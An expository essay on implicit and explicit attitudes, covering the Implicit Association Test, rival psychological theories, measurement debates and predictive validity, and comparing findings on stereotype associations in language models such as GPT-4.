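# Implicit and explicit attitudes in people and in language models

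## What explicit and implicit attitudes are, and how they are measured

In psychology, an attitude is a favorable or unfavorable disposition toward something, such as a person, group, place, or policy. An explicit attitude is one that people state when asked directly. Researchers infer an implicit attitude from how people perform on a task, without asking them about it. Psychologists have known for decades that the two can differ in the same person. More recently, researchers have found a similar difference in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

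In a typical case, a visitor to a psychology website chooses from a list the statement that she likes African Americans and European Americans equally. She then uses two keys to sort faces and words as fast as she can, and is quicker when "Black" shares a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good". *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) reports that 73 percent of White participants at Project Implicit, the nonprofit that runs the best-known site of this kind, have a score that, like hers, leans toward White people. Visitors' stated preferences are considerably weaker. Mahzarin Banaji, one of the founders of the field, does not think people like this visitor are lying. "They truly believe that their attitude is neutral," she told Harvard Magazine.

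*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model at the time, overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when asked to assign a wedding workshop and a management workshop to a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tends to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop.

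Results from both people and language models can suggest that an older prejudice remains beneath good manners or training acquired later. How well the results support this interpretation depends a good deal on what the tests measure.

### Direct and indirect measures

The direct way to measure an attitude is to ask people about it. The questionnaire in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) has five statements, ranging from a strong preference for one group to a strong preference for the other, with "equally" in the middle. It also has two "thermometers" on which people rate from 0 to 10 how warmly they feel toward each group. Subtracting one rating from the other gives a second estimate of the preference.

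An indirect measure infers an attitude from people's responses about something else. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, explain that if a researcher tells people she is measuring A and uses their answers to infer something about B, her direct measure of A is an indirect measure of B. In one of their examples, a 1974 experiment, male students judged a female student's essay to be better when a photograph showed an attractive author. Their judgments directly measured their opinion of the essay and indirectly measured their attitude toward the author's looks.

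Psychologists also separate attitudes from stereotypes. In their 2020 review *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Lai define an attitude as an association of something with positive or negative value, and a stereotype as an association of a group with a trait. Linking "Black" with "bad" is an attitude, while linking men with management is a stereotype, which someone can hold without liking men more than women. Bai and colleagues test for both and call both "bias", so the two opening cases are not perfect counterparts.

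### Where the idea came from

Toward the middle of the twentieth century, people began to report fewer openly negative views about race and gender. *Implicit Social Cognition* (2022) recounts that psychologists then had to ask whether they could still trust self-reports on subjects where everyone knew the respectable answer. In practice, they mostly kept using them. Greenwald and Banaji reviewed the 1989 issues of four social psychology journals and found 47 studies that measured an attitude. All 47 used a direct measure, and six also used an indirect one.

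Greenwald and Banaji drew their alternative from research on memory. When people have seen a list of animal names and can no longer recall it, they still complete the fragment MON___ as "monkey" more often than they otherwise would. Memory researchers called this implicit memory, meaning that past experience affects performance although the person does not remember it in the usual way. Greenwald and Banaji argued that attitudes can work like this too. They defined implicit attitudes as traces of past experience that people fail to identify by introspection, or identify inaccurately, and that shape favorable or unfavorable feeling, thought or action toward social objects. Because it includes inaccurate identification, the definition covers many everyday cases. For example, a student may remember that she got a high grade but never suspect that it affects her evaluation of the course.

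They also suggested that an influence that is implicit in this sense should often shrink or disappear once people notice it, which gives a way to check for one. In a 1983 telephone study by Schwarz and Clore, people rated their quality of life higher on sunny days than on rainy ones, but the difference vanished when the interviewer first had them describe the weather.

The 1995 paper said that no existing technique could measure how strong an implicit attitude is in one person compared with another. Three years later, Greenwald and two colleagues published one that could.

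### The Implicit Association Test

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which relies on people sorting faster when things they associate share a key. For example, most people sort faster when pleasant words share a key with flowers than when they share one with insects.

The standard test has seven blocks of trials. The example below uses race as its topic and the typical numbers from *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021).

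| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 | 20 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
| 4 | 40 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
| 5 | 30 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |
| 7 | 40 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |

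The first two blocks teach the sorting rules. In the combined blocks, faces and words alternate, so the person has to keep both rules in mind. Block 5 swaps the sides for the faces, and its ten extra trials help her unlearn the first arrangement. Without them, the pairing that comes first tends to look easier. For the same reason, researchers usually start half the participants with the other pairing. If she presses the wrong key, the timer keeps running until she presses the right one, so errors lengthen her response times. The procedure includes no questions about what she thinks of Black or White people.

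The score, D, compares her speed under the two pairings. Suppose she averages 900 milliseconds when Black faces share a key with good words and 750 when White faces do, and the standard deviation of all her response times, across both pairings, is 300. Then

D = (900 − 750) / 300 = 0.5

The Implicit Association Test score, D, is the difference between a person's average response times on the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of their response times. By convention, a positive score means a lean toward White people. Dividing by the standard deviation is necessary because slow people produce bigger gaps in milliseconds whatever their attitudes. Somebody who averages 600 milliseconds on one pairing and 500 on the other, with a standard deviation of 200, gets 0.5. The standard deviation includes the gap between the pairings as well as ordinary scatter, so D always falls between -2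 and 2. The full procedure calculates D separately for blocks 3 and 6 and for blocks 4 and 7, then averages the two results. It drops any response slower than ten seconds and excludes people who answer in under 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of the trials, since they are just hitting keys.

A score like this is a comparison, so 0.5 could come from warmth toward White people, coldness toward Black people, or some of each. People can also be slow for reasons that have little to do with liking. For example, they sort unfamiliar categories slowly, which makes those categories look disliked. The choice of examples also affects the score. Govan and Williams got different results from the flower and insect test when they used nettles and poison ivy as the flowers and included butterflies and fireflies among the insects.

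Researchers even disagree about whether a score of zero means no preference. Blanton and colleagues claimed in 2015 that, for race, the neutral point is about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean the test overstates the share of people with a pro-White preference by about 30 percent. Greenwald and colleagues reject this, citing an analysis of 36 studies whose results are consistent with zero being neutral.

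For any one person, the bigger problem is noise in the scores. Scores from two sittings correlate at about .50 on average, so the visitor who reported equal liking but got a pro-White score might well get a different score next week. That correlation is good enough for comparing groups, but Greenwald and colleagues say it does not justify treating a single result as a diagnosis. They compare the test to a blood pressure reading, which doctors take more than once, and report that an average of eight tests over two years reached a reliability of .89.

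### Three meanings of "implicit"

Arguments about implicit attitudes often slide between three meanings of the word without anyone noticing.

"Implicit" can mean unconscious. The 1995 definition encourages this reading, and for many years the Project Implicit website described implicit attitudes as ones that people are "unwilling or unable to report". Ratliff and Smith think the field should stop using the word in this sense. People can predict their own IAT scores with at least some success, and no current measure can prove that an effect is entirely unconscious.

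"Implicit" can also mean automatic, which is the sense Ratliff and Smith prefer. An automatic process has some mix of these features: it starts without intention, continues regardless of the person's goals, is fast, and takes little effort. They distinguish implicit from explicit bias mainly by whether people can keep the process from starting and whether they can override it once it has started. A person can be fully aware of an automatic reaction, such as flinching at a spider.

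"Implicit" can also mean only that researchers measured the attitude indirectly. Greenwald and Lai recommend this meaning, and Greenwald and Banaji had come to favor it by 2017. Researchers who disagree about the mind can still use it, because they can agree on whether people report their attitude in a task or researchers infer it.

One of these meanings can apply without the others. Someone may be fully aware of an association but unable to stop it from slowing her down, so it is automatic but not unconscious. A manager might deliberate for an hour over who runs which workshop, and his choice can serve as an indirect measure of his attitudes even if nothing about it is automatic.

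Only one sense of "implicit", that the attitude was measured indirectly, applies to language models without further argument. Bai and colleagues describe implicit bias in their introduction as automatic and unintentional, but they caution in their limitations section that indirect measurement implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states in either models or humans. Automaticity has a loose counterpart in models, since *Could you be wrong* (2025) points out that the usual test has the model pair words and write nothing further, which leaves it no room to reconsider. Whether awareness has a counterpart is less clear. ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its pairings when a follow-up question invited it to reconsider them, whereas GPT-4 largely failed to spot the bias when Bai and colleagues had it moderate its own answers. Differences between the prompts may fully explain these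 results. It seems best to use "implicit" only to mean that an attitude was measured indirectly, and to treat awareness and automaticity as open questions.

### How a language model comes by its associations

A base model learns only by predicting text. Its developers collect a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over a very large number of repetitions, the model picks up grammar, facts, and the ways people write about each other, which differ by group. In everyday English, according to *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, female terms appear near family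 words more often than male terms do, and African-American names appear near negative words more often than European-American names do. A model that predicts such text well tends to absorb these patterns, even if no writer stated a prejudice. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that much simpler programs, which represent a word only by the words that occur around it, already show associations resembling human IAT results.

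After pretraining, developers commonly train the base model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and developers adjust the weights so that it produces more of the kind people prefer. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Bai and colleagues say all eight models they tested went through it. The raters judge the text in front of them, so they will mark down an answer agreeing that women are bad managers but may find nothing to object to in one that has Julia leading the wedding workshop. Still, the training changes the weights, which also store the associations, so it could weaken an association or teach the model when not to express it. Bai and colleagues compare alignment to the way people absorb egalitarian norms, but they state the comparison conditionally.

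### Five claims in the layered picture

The picture of an old attitude under a newer one bundles together at least five claims about an agent, human or machine:

1. Direct and indirect measures of its attitudes disagree.
2. Two distinct states cause the disagreement.
3. The implicit state steers its conduct.
4. Later moral training covers the earlier attitude without changing it.
5. The implicit attitude is what it really values.

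People often go from the top of this list to the bottom in one breath. Every step down needs evidence of its own.

It is easiest to show that the measures disagree, although how much they disagree depends heavily on the subject. In Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji's data, IAT scores calculated with the original scoring method correlated with self-reports at only .11 for attitudes toward the old and the young, but at .69 for a preference between George W. Bush and Al Gore. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when language models were questioned directly, but in most cases the same models paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

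A single underlying attitude could produce different results on implicit and explicit measures. The results would differ if the measures were noisy, or if people answered one honestly and the other politely. According to Replication Index, a blog critical of the IAT, race IAT scores and self-reports correlate highly after correcting for measurement error, though the correction in Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji gave a correlation of only about .47. A language model might simply have learned different responses to different kinds of prompt.

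Even if a person's implicit and explicit attitudes are two separate states, the implicit one may have very little effect. It might appear only as a delay of 150 milliseconds in a sorting task, or the person might notice it and stop it before it affects her behavior. Similarly, a model could pair words in stereotyped ways and still treat job applicants alike.

An implicit attitude could also influence behavior even if it isn't a fixed attitude hidden by moral norms. According to Ratliff and Smith, scores on the Project Implicit site favoring straight over gay people moved 65 percent of the way toward neutral between 2007 and 2020, which fits poorly with the idea that social norms can hide an implicit attitude but never change it. The attitude may not be especially old, either. On one view they describe, the "bias of crowds", a score mostly reflects what a person's current surroundings bring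 to mind. In a model, alignment training might weaken an association but leave it strong enough to change the outcome of a close decision.

Finally, the early attitude may survive intact. A woman who grew up among people who despised the next village may feel the old reflex all her life, reject it, and correct for it every time. Reaction times cannot show whether the reflex or the correction reflects her values. The psychologists who ran the early IAT website used the word "prejudiced" only for people who endorse negative attitudes or discrimination, and told visitors that many people who show an automatic preference for White people are not prejudiced by that standard. This is a sensible definition, but it gives no reason to reject the view that people's reflexes reveal what they value.

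## Theories of one attitude or two

When someone's stated views and reaction times conflict, she may have two attitudes, or one attitude that shows differently in different circumstances. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1980s, and some of them doubt that reaction times reveal an attitude at all. An example helps to compare their theories. Ruth, a White hiring manager, sincerely says that she regards Black and White people as equals, but her IAT score leans toward White people. She has to choose a team leader from two applicants, one Black and one White.

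### An old response under a newer one

Patricia Devine gave the classic version of the layered picture in *Stereotypes and Prejudice* (1989). She argued that children learn their culture's stereotypes before they can question them. A person who later rejects a stereotype has therefore known it for much longer than she has held her own beliefs, and it has come to mind far more often. So it comes to mind automatically when she meets a member of the group, while she has to think of her own beliefs deliberately. To respond without prejudice, she must suppress the stereotype and replace it with her own beliefs, which takes time and effort.

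Devine took the idea of an override from research on word recognition. In a 1977 experiment, Neely told people to expect the name of a bird after the word "body". When a quarter of a second separated the two words, "body" still made people faster at recognizing related words such as "arm". When the gap was two seconds, they were faster at recognizing bird names and slower at recognizing parts of the body.

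Devine proposed that the stereotype is equally strong and equally hard to avoid in prejudiced and unprejudiced people, who differ only in what they believe and what they do after it comes to mind. She ran three studies with White psychology students, using the Modern Racism Scale, a questionnaire, to divide them into high- and low-prejudice groups.

In the first study, 40 students listed the contents of the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it. The two groups' lists were so similar that judges who read them could not tell which group a student belonged to. Every student mentioned aggression or crime.

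The second study tested whether the stereotype affected students' judgments before they could override it. Students pressed a button to show whether something had flashed to the left or right of a central dot. Each flash was a word that lasted 80 milliseconds before a jumble of letters replaced it, which was too brief for people to read. When 12 other students tried to guess the words, they got 20 right out of 1,200. For some students 80 percent of the words related to the stereotype, and for others 20 percent did, but none of the words directly concerned hostility. The students then read about Donald, a man of unspecified race who demands his money back from a store clerk and refuses to pay his rent until someone repaints his apartment. Those who had seen more stereotype-related words rated him as more hostile (7.52 versus 6.87 on a ten-point scale). The effect did not differ reliably between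 high- and low-prejudice students.

In the third study, 67 students had ten minutes to anonymously write down their own thoughts about Black Americans. Sixty percent of the high-prejudice group mentioned hostility or violence, compared with 9 percent of the low-prejudice group. The low-prejudice group wrote mostly about equality or argued against the stereotype.

Devine's weakest claim is that the stereotype is equally strong in everyone. She had only 78 students across eight conditions, so finding no difference is poor evidence that none exists. With one of her two word lists, the effect was even slightly reversed for low-prejudice students. Her words included traits such as "lazy" as well as names for the group, so her results may show that the parts of the stereotype are linked in everybody's memory, but not that meeting a Black person is enough to activate it. Locke, MacLeod and Walker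 (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticized her evidence on several grounds and developed another way to test the theory. The third study shows what low-prejudice students wrote, but Devine only infers that they had to suppress something else first.

She did not regard the automatic response as prejudice in itself, since people can know a stereotype without believing it. She pointed out that feminists, for example, may know the stereotype of women. Nearly twenty years later, Medical Xpress (2008) quoted her as saying that people have "these biases at the ready whether we condone them or not".

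Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler extended the idea to attitudes in general in *A Model of Dual Attitudes* (2000). They proposed that when people change their minds, the old attitude can survive as an automatic response, whereas most theorists had assumed that the new attitude replaces it. People need enough mental capacity to retrieve the new attitude and override the old one, so they may fall back on the old one when they are tired or busy. The automatic response can be an opinion that a person once held wholeheartedly, about a group, a food or a former friend, whereas in Devine's theory it is a stereotype that the person may never have believed. If the theory of dual attitudes is right, researchers who relied on questionnaires have overestimated how easily people change their attitudes.

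Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio described a different kind of conflict in 1986. Their theory of aversive racism concerns White people who sincerely value equality and think of themselves as unprejudiced, but feel uneasy around Black people without acknowledging it. They avoid doing anything they would recognize as racist, but discriminate when the right course is unclear and they can find a reason unrelated to race. In a hiring experiment Dovidio and Gaertner published in 2000, White students treated Black and White candidates alike when the candidates were clearly strong or clearly weak. When the qualifications were mixed, they recommended Black candidates less often than White ones.

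Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen (2006) also propose two processes, but each can influence the other. When a person meets a job applicant, he activates associations in her mind, whether or not she thinks they are true, and these produce a gut reaction. She then puts the reaction into words, for instance "I don't like this applicant", and checks it against her other beliefs. Suppose she believes that it is wrong to dislike people for their race and that she has no other reason to dislike him. The three thoughts don't fit together, so she has to give one up. Often she rejects the gut reaction and reports a different opinion. She can instead find some other fault in the applicant and adopt the gut reaction as her considered view.

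Thinking can also influence associations by activating them. Someone who thinks "it isn't true that old people are bad drivers" brings old people and bad driving to mind together. Denying a stereotype may therefore not weaken the association, and Gawronski and Bodenhausen expect affirming something new, such as that old people drive carefully, to work better.

### One attitude, or something else

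Russell Fazio's 1990 MODE model (short for "motivation and opportunity as determinants") involves only one attitude. Fazio and Olson (2013), in *The MODE model*, treat an attitude as a link in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it. If the link is strong, the evaluation comes to mind as soon as a person encounters the thing and affects how she perceives it. She can correct for the evaluation if she has both the motivation and the opportunity (time and mental energy) to do so. If she lacks either, the attitude tends to guide what she does.

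Sanbonmatsu and Fazio tested this by having people read about two department stores. One was better overall, but the other had the better camera department. People then had to say where they would buy a camera, so relying on their general attitude would lead them to the wrong store. They became more likely to pick the store with the better cameras only when they both had plenty of time and expected to explain their choice in public.

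On this view, the visitor who reports equal liking and gets a pro-White IAT score may have only one attitude and correct for it when she answers the questionnaire. Fazio and Olson also disagree with Devine about how similar people's automatic responses are. In their priming task, a Black or White face appears briefly before a word that participants classify as good or bad. Some White participants classify bad words faster after Black faces, some show no difference, and others show a pro-Black bias.

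Jan De Houwer objects to the assumption that indirect measures pick up only associations. An association connects two ideas without specifying how they are related. "I am good" and "I want to be good" both connect the self with goodness, but they are different thoughts. De Houwer believes that people respond based on propositions, which can be true or false, and that propositions can come to mind automatically. In a 2006 experiment, he told people which nonsense words would later appear with pleasant pictures and which with unpleasant ones. Their IAT scores shifted before they had seen any pairings, which is hard to explain if associations only build up through repeated experience. Sherman and Klein (2021), in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, also conclude that reasoning with propositions can be automatic in some ways and that associative processes aren't always automatic.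 Ruth's quick response could therefore be a belief rather than an association.

In a 2016 essay, the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that attitudes are character traits, like courage, rather than mental states. A brave person has a mixture of beliefs, feelings and habits that together incline her to act bravely, and no single one of them is her courage. In the same way, Ruth's attitude toward Black people is her overall tendency to think, feel and act toward them in certain ways. Questionnaires and the IAT measure different parts of the mixture behind that tendency, so their results can differ even though she has only one attitude.

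In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg try to explain why one person's implicit bias score can change a good deal between sittings while the averages for cities and countries are very stable. They think a score mostly reflects a person's current surroundings. They compare implicit bias to a wave going around a stadium, which nobody would explain by measuring each fan's personal tendency to stand up.

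Paul Connor and Ellen Evers replied in 2020 that measurement error would produce the same pattern. If each score is an imprecise measure of a person's lasting trait, averaging thousands of scores will cancel out the errors and the average will look stable. Long follow-ups can help separate the two explanations, because if scores depend on circumstances, a person's earlier and later scores should correlate less as circumstances change. Schimmack's *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021) cites a study of more than 3,000 medical students whose first-year IAT scores correlated .37 with their fourth-year scores and .40 with their scores during residency. The correlation did not fall over the longer interval, which favors Connor and Evers's explanation, although people's surroundings can also stay much the same for years.

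On the distributional account, associations reflect which words and things occur together, whatever the person feels about them. In *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (2022), David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz tested this with words that most people rate as neutral, such as "cause", which in everyday English tends to come before words like "death", "pain" and "trouble". In priming tasks, neutral verbs that usually appear with bad things made people quicker to recognize something bad, much as "hate" did. Neutral verbs that usually appear with good things had the opposite effect, and verbs with no such pattern, such as "reply", had neither effect.

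A person can show a bias against the word "cause" on an indirect measure without having anything we would normally call an attitude toward it. Race scores may not arise in the same way, since people have many other sources of feelings about racial groups. The distributional account needs the least adjustment to apply to language models, which begin by learning from text. Devine's theory would apply to them only if later training taught the model to suppress an association it still has.

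### What the theories predict about Ruth

Suppose Ruth has two minutes to choose instead of an hour. Wilson and colleagues would expect any old preference for White people to show in her choice. Devine would expect the stereotype to affect Ruth as much as it affects an openly prejudiced colleague. Fazio and Olson would expect hurrying her to do harm only if her automatic reaction to the Black applicant is negative. Even then, they would expect the full hour to help only if she wants to correct for that reaction.

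Gaertner and Dovidio would say that Ruth's choice depends more on the applications than on how much time she has. If the Black applicant is clearly better, they would expect her to choose him. If each applicant has strengths the other lacks, she may spend the whole hour finding respectable reasons to prefer the White one. Gawronski and Bodenhausen also allow for this, because thinking can produce reasons for a gut reaction as well as against it.

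The theories also differ on how to change Ruth's automatic reaction. According to Wilson and colleagues, a persuasive talk about discrimination may change what she says without changing her older attitude. De Houwer would expect the talk to affect her automatic response too, if she believes it. But the thought "Employers treat Black applicants badly" connects Black people with something bad, so it might push her IAT score further toward a preference for White people while making her a fairer manager. Payne and colleagues would instead change her surroundings, expecting her score to move toward neutral while she worked at a company with many Black executives and to move back if she left. On the distributional account, her automatic reaction would change slowly, as she heard and read different things.

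Machery's theory does not predict any single decision. To know Ruth's attitude, he would need to see how she treats many applicants and colleagues in many situations.

### How far the measures agree

Measures of implicit and explicit attitudes correlate, though not strongly, so the two kinds of attitude are not entirely independent. In a meta-analysis of 126 studies, Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005) found an average correlation of .24 between IAT scores and self-reports. The correlation was higher when people gave their self-reports more spontaneously and when the content of the two measures matched more closely.

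This is a problem for Devine's theory. If the stereotype came to mind equally strongly in everyone, automatic responses should be unrelated to how prejudiced people say they are. She could reply that some people also control their responses during the IAT. The finding about spontaneity fits Fazio's theory, since people who answer quickly have less opportunity to correct themselves. *Biased by our imaginings* describes an experiment by Jason Nier that also fits his theory. IAT scores and answers to the Modern Racism Scale were significantly related when participants believed that the researchers could detect their true attitudes.

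A correlation of .24 looks too low for two measures of the same thing, but measurement error lowers every correlation. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the IAT has a reliability of .50, its typical correlation between sittings, and a questionnaire has a reliability of .80, the two would correlate at only √(.50 × .80) = .63 even if they measured exactly the same attitude. Correcting the observed correlation of .24 for this unreliability gives a true correlation of about .38. Random error therefore explains only part of the gap between the measures, and anyone who believes in a single attitude has to explain the rest.

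IAT scores may partly reflect how people handle the task. Sherman and Klein illustrate this with the Stroop test, in which people name the color of the ink while ignoring the word it spells. An adult does well by overcoming the habit of reading, while a small child who can't read does equally well with no habit to overcome. Similarly, one person may get a mild IAT score because her associations are weak, and another because she is good at overcoming strong ones. In Sherman and Klein's research, age differences in implicit bias came from differences in self-regulation, not in associations. So even if people do have a lower layer of attitudes, the IAT doesn't measure that layer alone.

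People can also adjust their behavior on indirect measures. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht discusses a review by Corneille and Gawronski that rejects six common claims about why implicit measures are better than self-reports. One is that implicit measures are immune to social pressure. Gawronski himself developed one of the leading two-process theories.

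A better test of the layered picture is to compare two indirect measures. If both reach something that self-reports miss, they should agree with each other. Schimmack gives these correlations from a large data set collected by Bar-Anan and Vianello:

| Topic | Self-rating and IAT | Self-rating and priming | IAT and priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | .31 | .15 | .24 |
| Politics | .63 | .39 | .38 |
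| Self-esteem | .13 | -.05 | .02 |

On all three topics, the IAT correlates more closely with self-ratings than with priming. Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto and a persistent critic of the test, counts this against the idea of a separate implicit attitude. But priming scores tend to be noisy, which would lower their correlation with the IAT. A fairer test is whether priming correlates more closely with the IAT or with self-ratings. On race, it correlates more closely with the IAT, even though the IAT is probably noisier than self-ratings. This is some support for a separate implicit attitude on race, but there is no sign of one on politics.

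### One factor or two

Factor analysis is a more systematic way to deal with error. Researchers give people several measures and treat what the measures have in common as a single underlying quantity, called a factor. They can then test whether one factor explains the correlations among all the direct and indirect measures or they need two.

Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Measures*, tested 93 students four times, at intervals of two weeks. Each time the students took a standard IAT, an IAT with a strict time limit for each response, a priming task and the Modern Racism Scale. The raw correlations among the three indirect measures averaged only .19. After the researchers corrected for error, the average rose to .63, and a single implicit factor could account for the correlations. That factor correlated .45 with explicit prejudice, significantly less than the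 indirect measures correlated with one another after correction, and the researchers reported that a one-factor model did not fit the data.

The two factors may partly reflect the choice of measures. Two of the three indirect measures were IATs, so they could agree because they share a procedure, and all the explicit scores came from one questionnaire. Nosek and Smyth (2007), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test*, also found that two related factors fit the data better than one, in 287 people and on up to seven topics. But they used only one IAT for each topic, which makes it hard to separate an implicit attitude from the peculiarities of that IAT.

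In a preprint, *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019), Schimmack reanalyzed Cunningham's data using a model with one racial attitude and allowances for measures that share a procedure. He describes the final version as fitting better than the original, but by his own figures both models score .977 on a common index of fit, where 1 is the best possible. The result was similar for Bar-Anan and Vianello's data on race, where a model with two attitudes scored .975 and a model with one attitude and a separate IAT factor scored .973.

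Such close results are unsurprising because the models are so similar. Both include a factor that the IATs share with each other but not with the questionnaires. Bar-Anan and Vianello interpret this factor as an implicit attitude and Schimmack interprets it as a side effect of the procedure, but model fit can't show which interpretation is right.

The evidence for a separate implicit attitude also depends on the topic. In Schimmack's analysis of political preferences, the implicit and explicit factors correlate at .89, which leaves little room for a hidden political attitude. Different indirect measures of self-esteem barely agree with one another, so it is unclear whether they measure self-esteem at all. The results for race fall somewhere between these two cases.

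Two groups of researchers replied to Schimmack's 2021 critique. Vianello and Bar-Anan, in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?*, showed that other reasonable ways of building the model lead to different conclusions. Schimmack answered that their model had strange features, including a political IAT that was negatively related to the factor meant to represent the IAT method. Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham, in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021), argued that his findings were compatible with several existing theories of automatic thought.

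Their argument is reasonable, since under Fazio's theory we would expect direct and indirect measures to reflect the same attitude. But it is a problem for anyone who believes that people hold separate implicit and explicit attitudes. Schimmack also asked why researchers should use the IAT if it measures the same thing as a cheaper questionnaire.

In a much larger study, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) brought together researchers with opposing views to test 2,114 White Americans. According to Schimmack's commentary, *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, the implicit and explicit factors in their main model correlate at .41. He objects that one of the four indirect measures, a priming task, shares less than 1 percent of its variance with the implicit factor. That factor is based mainly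 on two versions of the IAT, and the model does not account for their similarity.

When Schimmack added that allowance and two others, a single factor fit the data very well. With different assumptions, he estimated the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes at about .74, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .56 to .92, which excludes a perfect correlation. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, also got a good fit by placing a general racial attitude above the implicit and explicit factors. But a general factor with only two others beneath it is largely another way to describe the correlation between them, so the good fit is little evidence that people have just one attitude.

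Implicit and explicit measures of racial attitudes most likely overlap substantially but not completely. Fazio can accept this, and so can Gawronski and Bodenhausen. The weak agreement between priming and the IAT is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that a single implicit attitude is stored in memory. Machery would expect different measures to pick up different things. So would Sherman and Klein, who think that people construct these evaluations as needed from whatever knowledge the task and setting bring to mind.

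### Whether people know their implicit attitudes

Theories differ on how much awareness matters. Gawronski (2019) explains that the IAT came out of research on implicit memory, where lack of awareness is central, while priming measures came out of Fazio's work on automatic attitudes, which people may be well aware of.

In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five IATs before taking them. Each IAT was about a different pair of social groups. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* combines 17 exact replications, all by Hahn or under his close supervision. After a statistical correction, people's predictions correlated with their actual results at .56 on average, with .61 in laboratory studies and .37 online. These correlations are within each person, so they show that people can tell which of their scores will be higher, but someone could get the order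 right and still badly underestimate every score.

People might also predict their results well just by knowing which groups their society looks down on, without looking inward. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, checked this with five tests of gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge explained part of people's accuracy, but their own predictions matched their scores better than the typical pattern of scores or a randomly chosen participant's predictions did. People can even predict their results for baked goods, with an average correlation of .41 in *Awareness and Calibration*. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the finding to other indirect measures.

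Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris suspected that people predict their implicit attitudes by inferring them from what they know about themselves. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, they created new attitudes in 4,448 participants and pushed the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions, so that anyone who guessed from her explicit attitude would guess wrong. In some of the four studies, people's predictions were unrelated to their implicit attitudes. In the others, only people whose two attitudes agreed could predict accurately. Kurdi and his colleagues conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people who predict them successfully do so by inference.

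Philosophers make a similar distinction between introspecting an attitude and inferring it from one's own behavior. *A Patchier Picture Still* questions whether inference can explain Hahn's results, because participants made their predictions before they could observe how they did on the test. But Ruth has had years to notice how she reacts to different people, so she has plenty of evidence to infer from. Participants in Kurdi's experiments had no such history with their new attitudes. This difference could explain both sets of results, since people may know their familiar reactions fairly well without direct access to what produces them.

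Hahn's findings most strongly challenge theories that define implicit attitudes as unconscious, and they make it less plausible that people like Ruth are unaware of their own unease, as the theory of aversive racism suggests. They pose little problem for Devine's theory, in which low-prejudice people need only override the stereotype. Kurdi's experiments are a problem for Fazio's theory. Participants had much less reason to disguise their feelings about attitudes created in a laboratory than they would about race, yet their implicit and explicit attitudes still moved in opposite directions. Gawronski and Bodenhausen can explain this easily, because in their theory a person can form an association that she doesn't believe. De Houwer can explain it too, provided that only part of what people believe comes to mind when they have to respond quickly.

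## Whether implicit scores predict behavior

On the layered picture, an implicit attitude influences what a person does. To test this, psychologists give people an indirect measure, observe how they treat members of different groups, and check whether those with stronger pro-White scores also treat Black people worse. On average they do, but the relationship is weak. Psychologists still disagree about how weak it is, why it varies so much between studies, and whether it matters.

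### What a correlation means for one person and for many

Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1. At 0, someone's score doesn't help to predict her behavior, and at 1 it predicts her behavior perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in behavior (a measure of how much people differ) that the scores account for. For a correlation of .27, which is about what the first large review found,

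.27² = .073

or about 7 percent. The other 93 percent comes from everything else that makes people differ, including errors in measuring their behavior.

Suppose a company gives the race IAT to 100 hiring managers, and their scores correlate at .27 with how much they favor White applicants. If scores and behavior both follow a bell curve, about 29 of the 50 managers with above-average scores will favor White applicants more than the average manager does, compared with 25 by chance. The other 21 will favor White applicants less than average, so the company would wrong many people if it treated a high score as proof of discrimination. Knowing a manager's score would reduce the typical error in predicting how much that manager favors White applicants by only about 4 percent.

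*Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* reanalyzes two influential studies from 2001 and 2005. Adding race IAT scores reduced prediction errors only very slightly, and the results changed with the statistical model and the handling of outliers.

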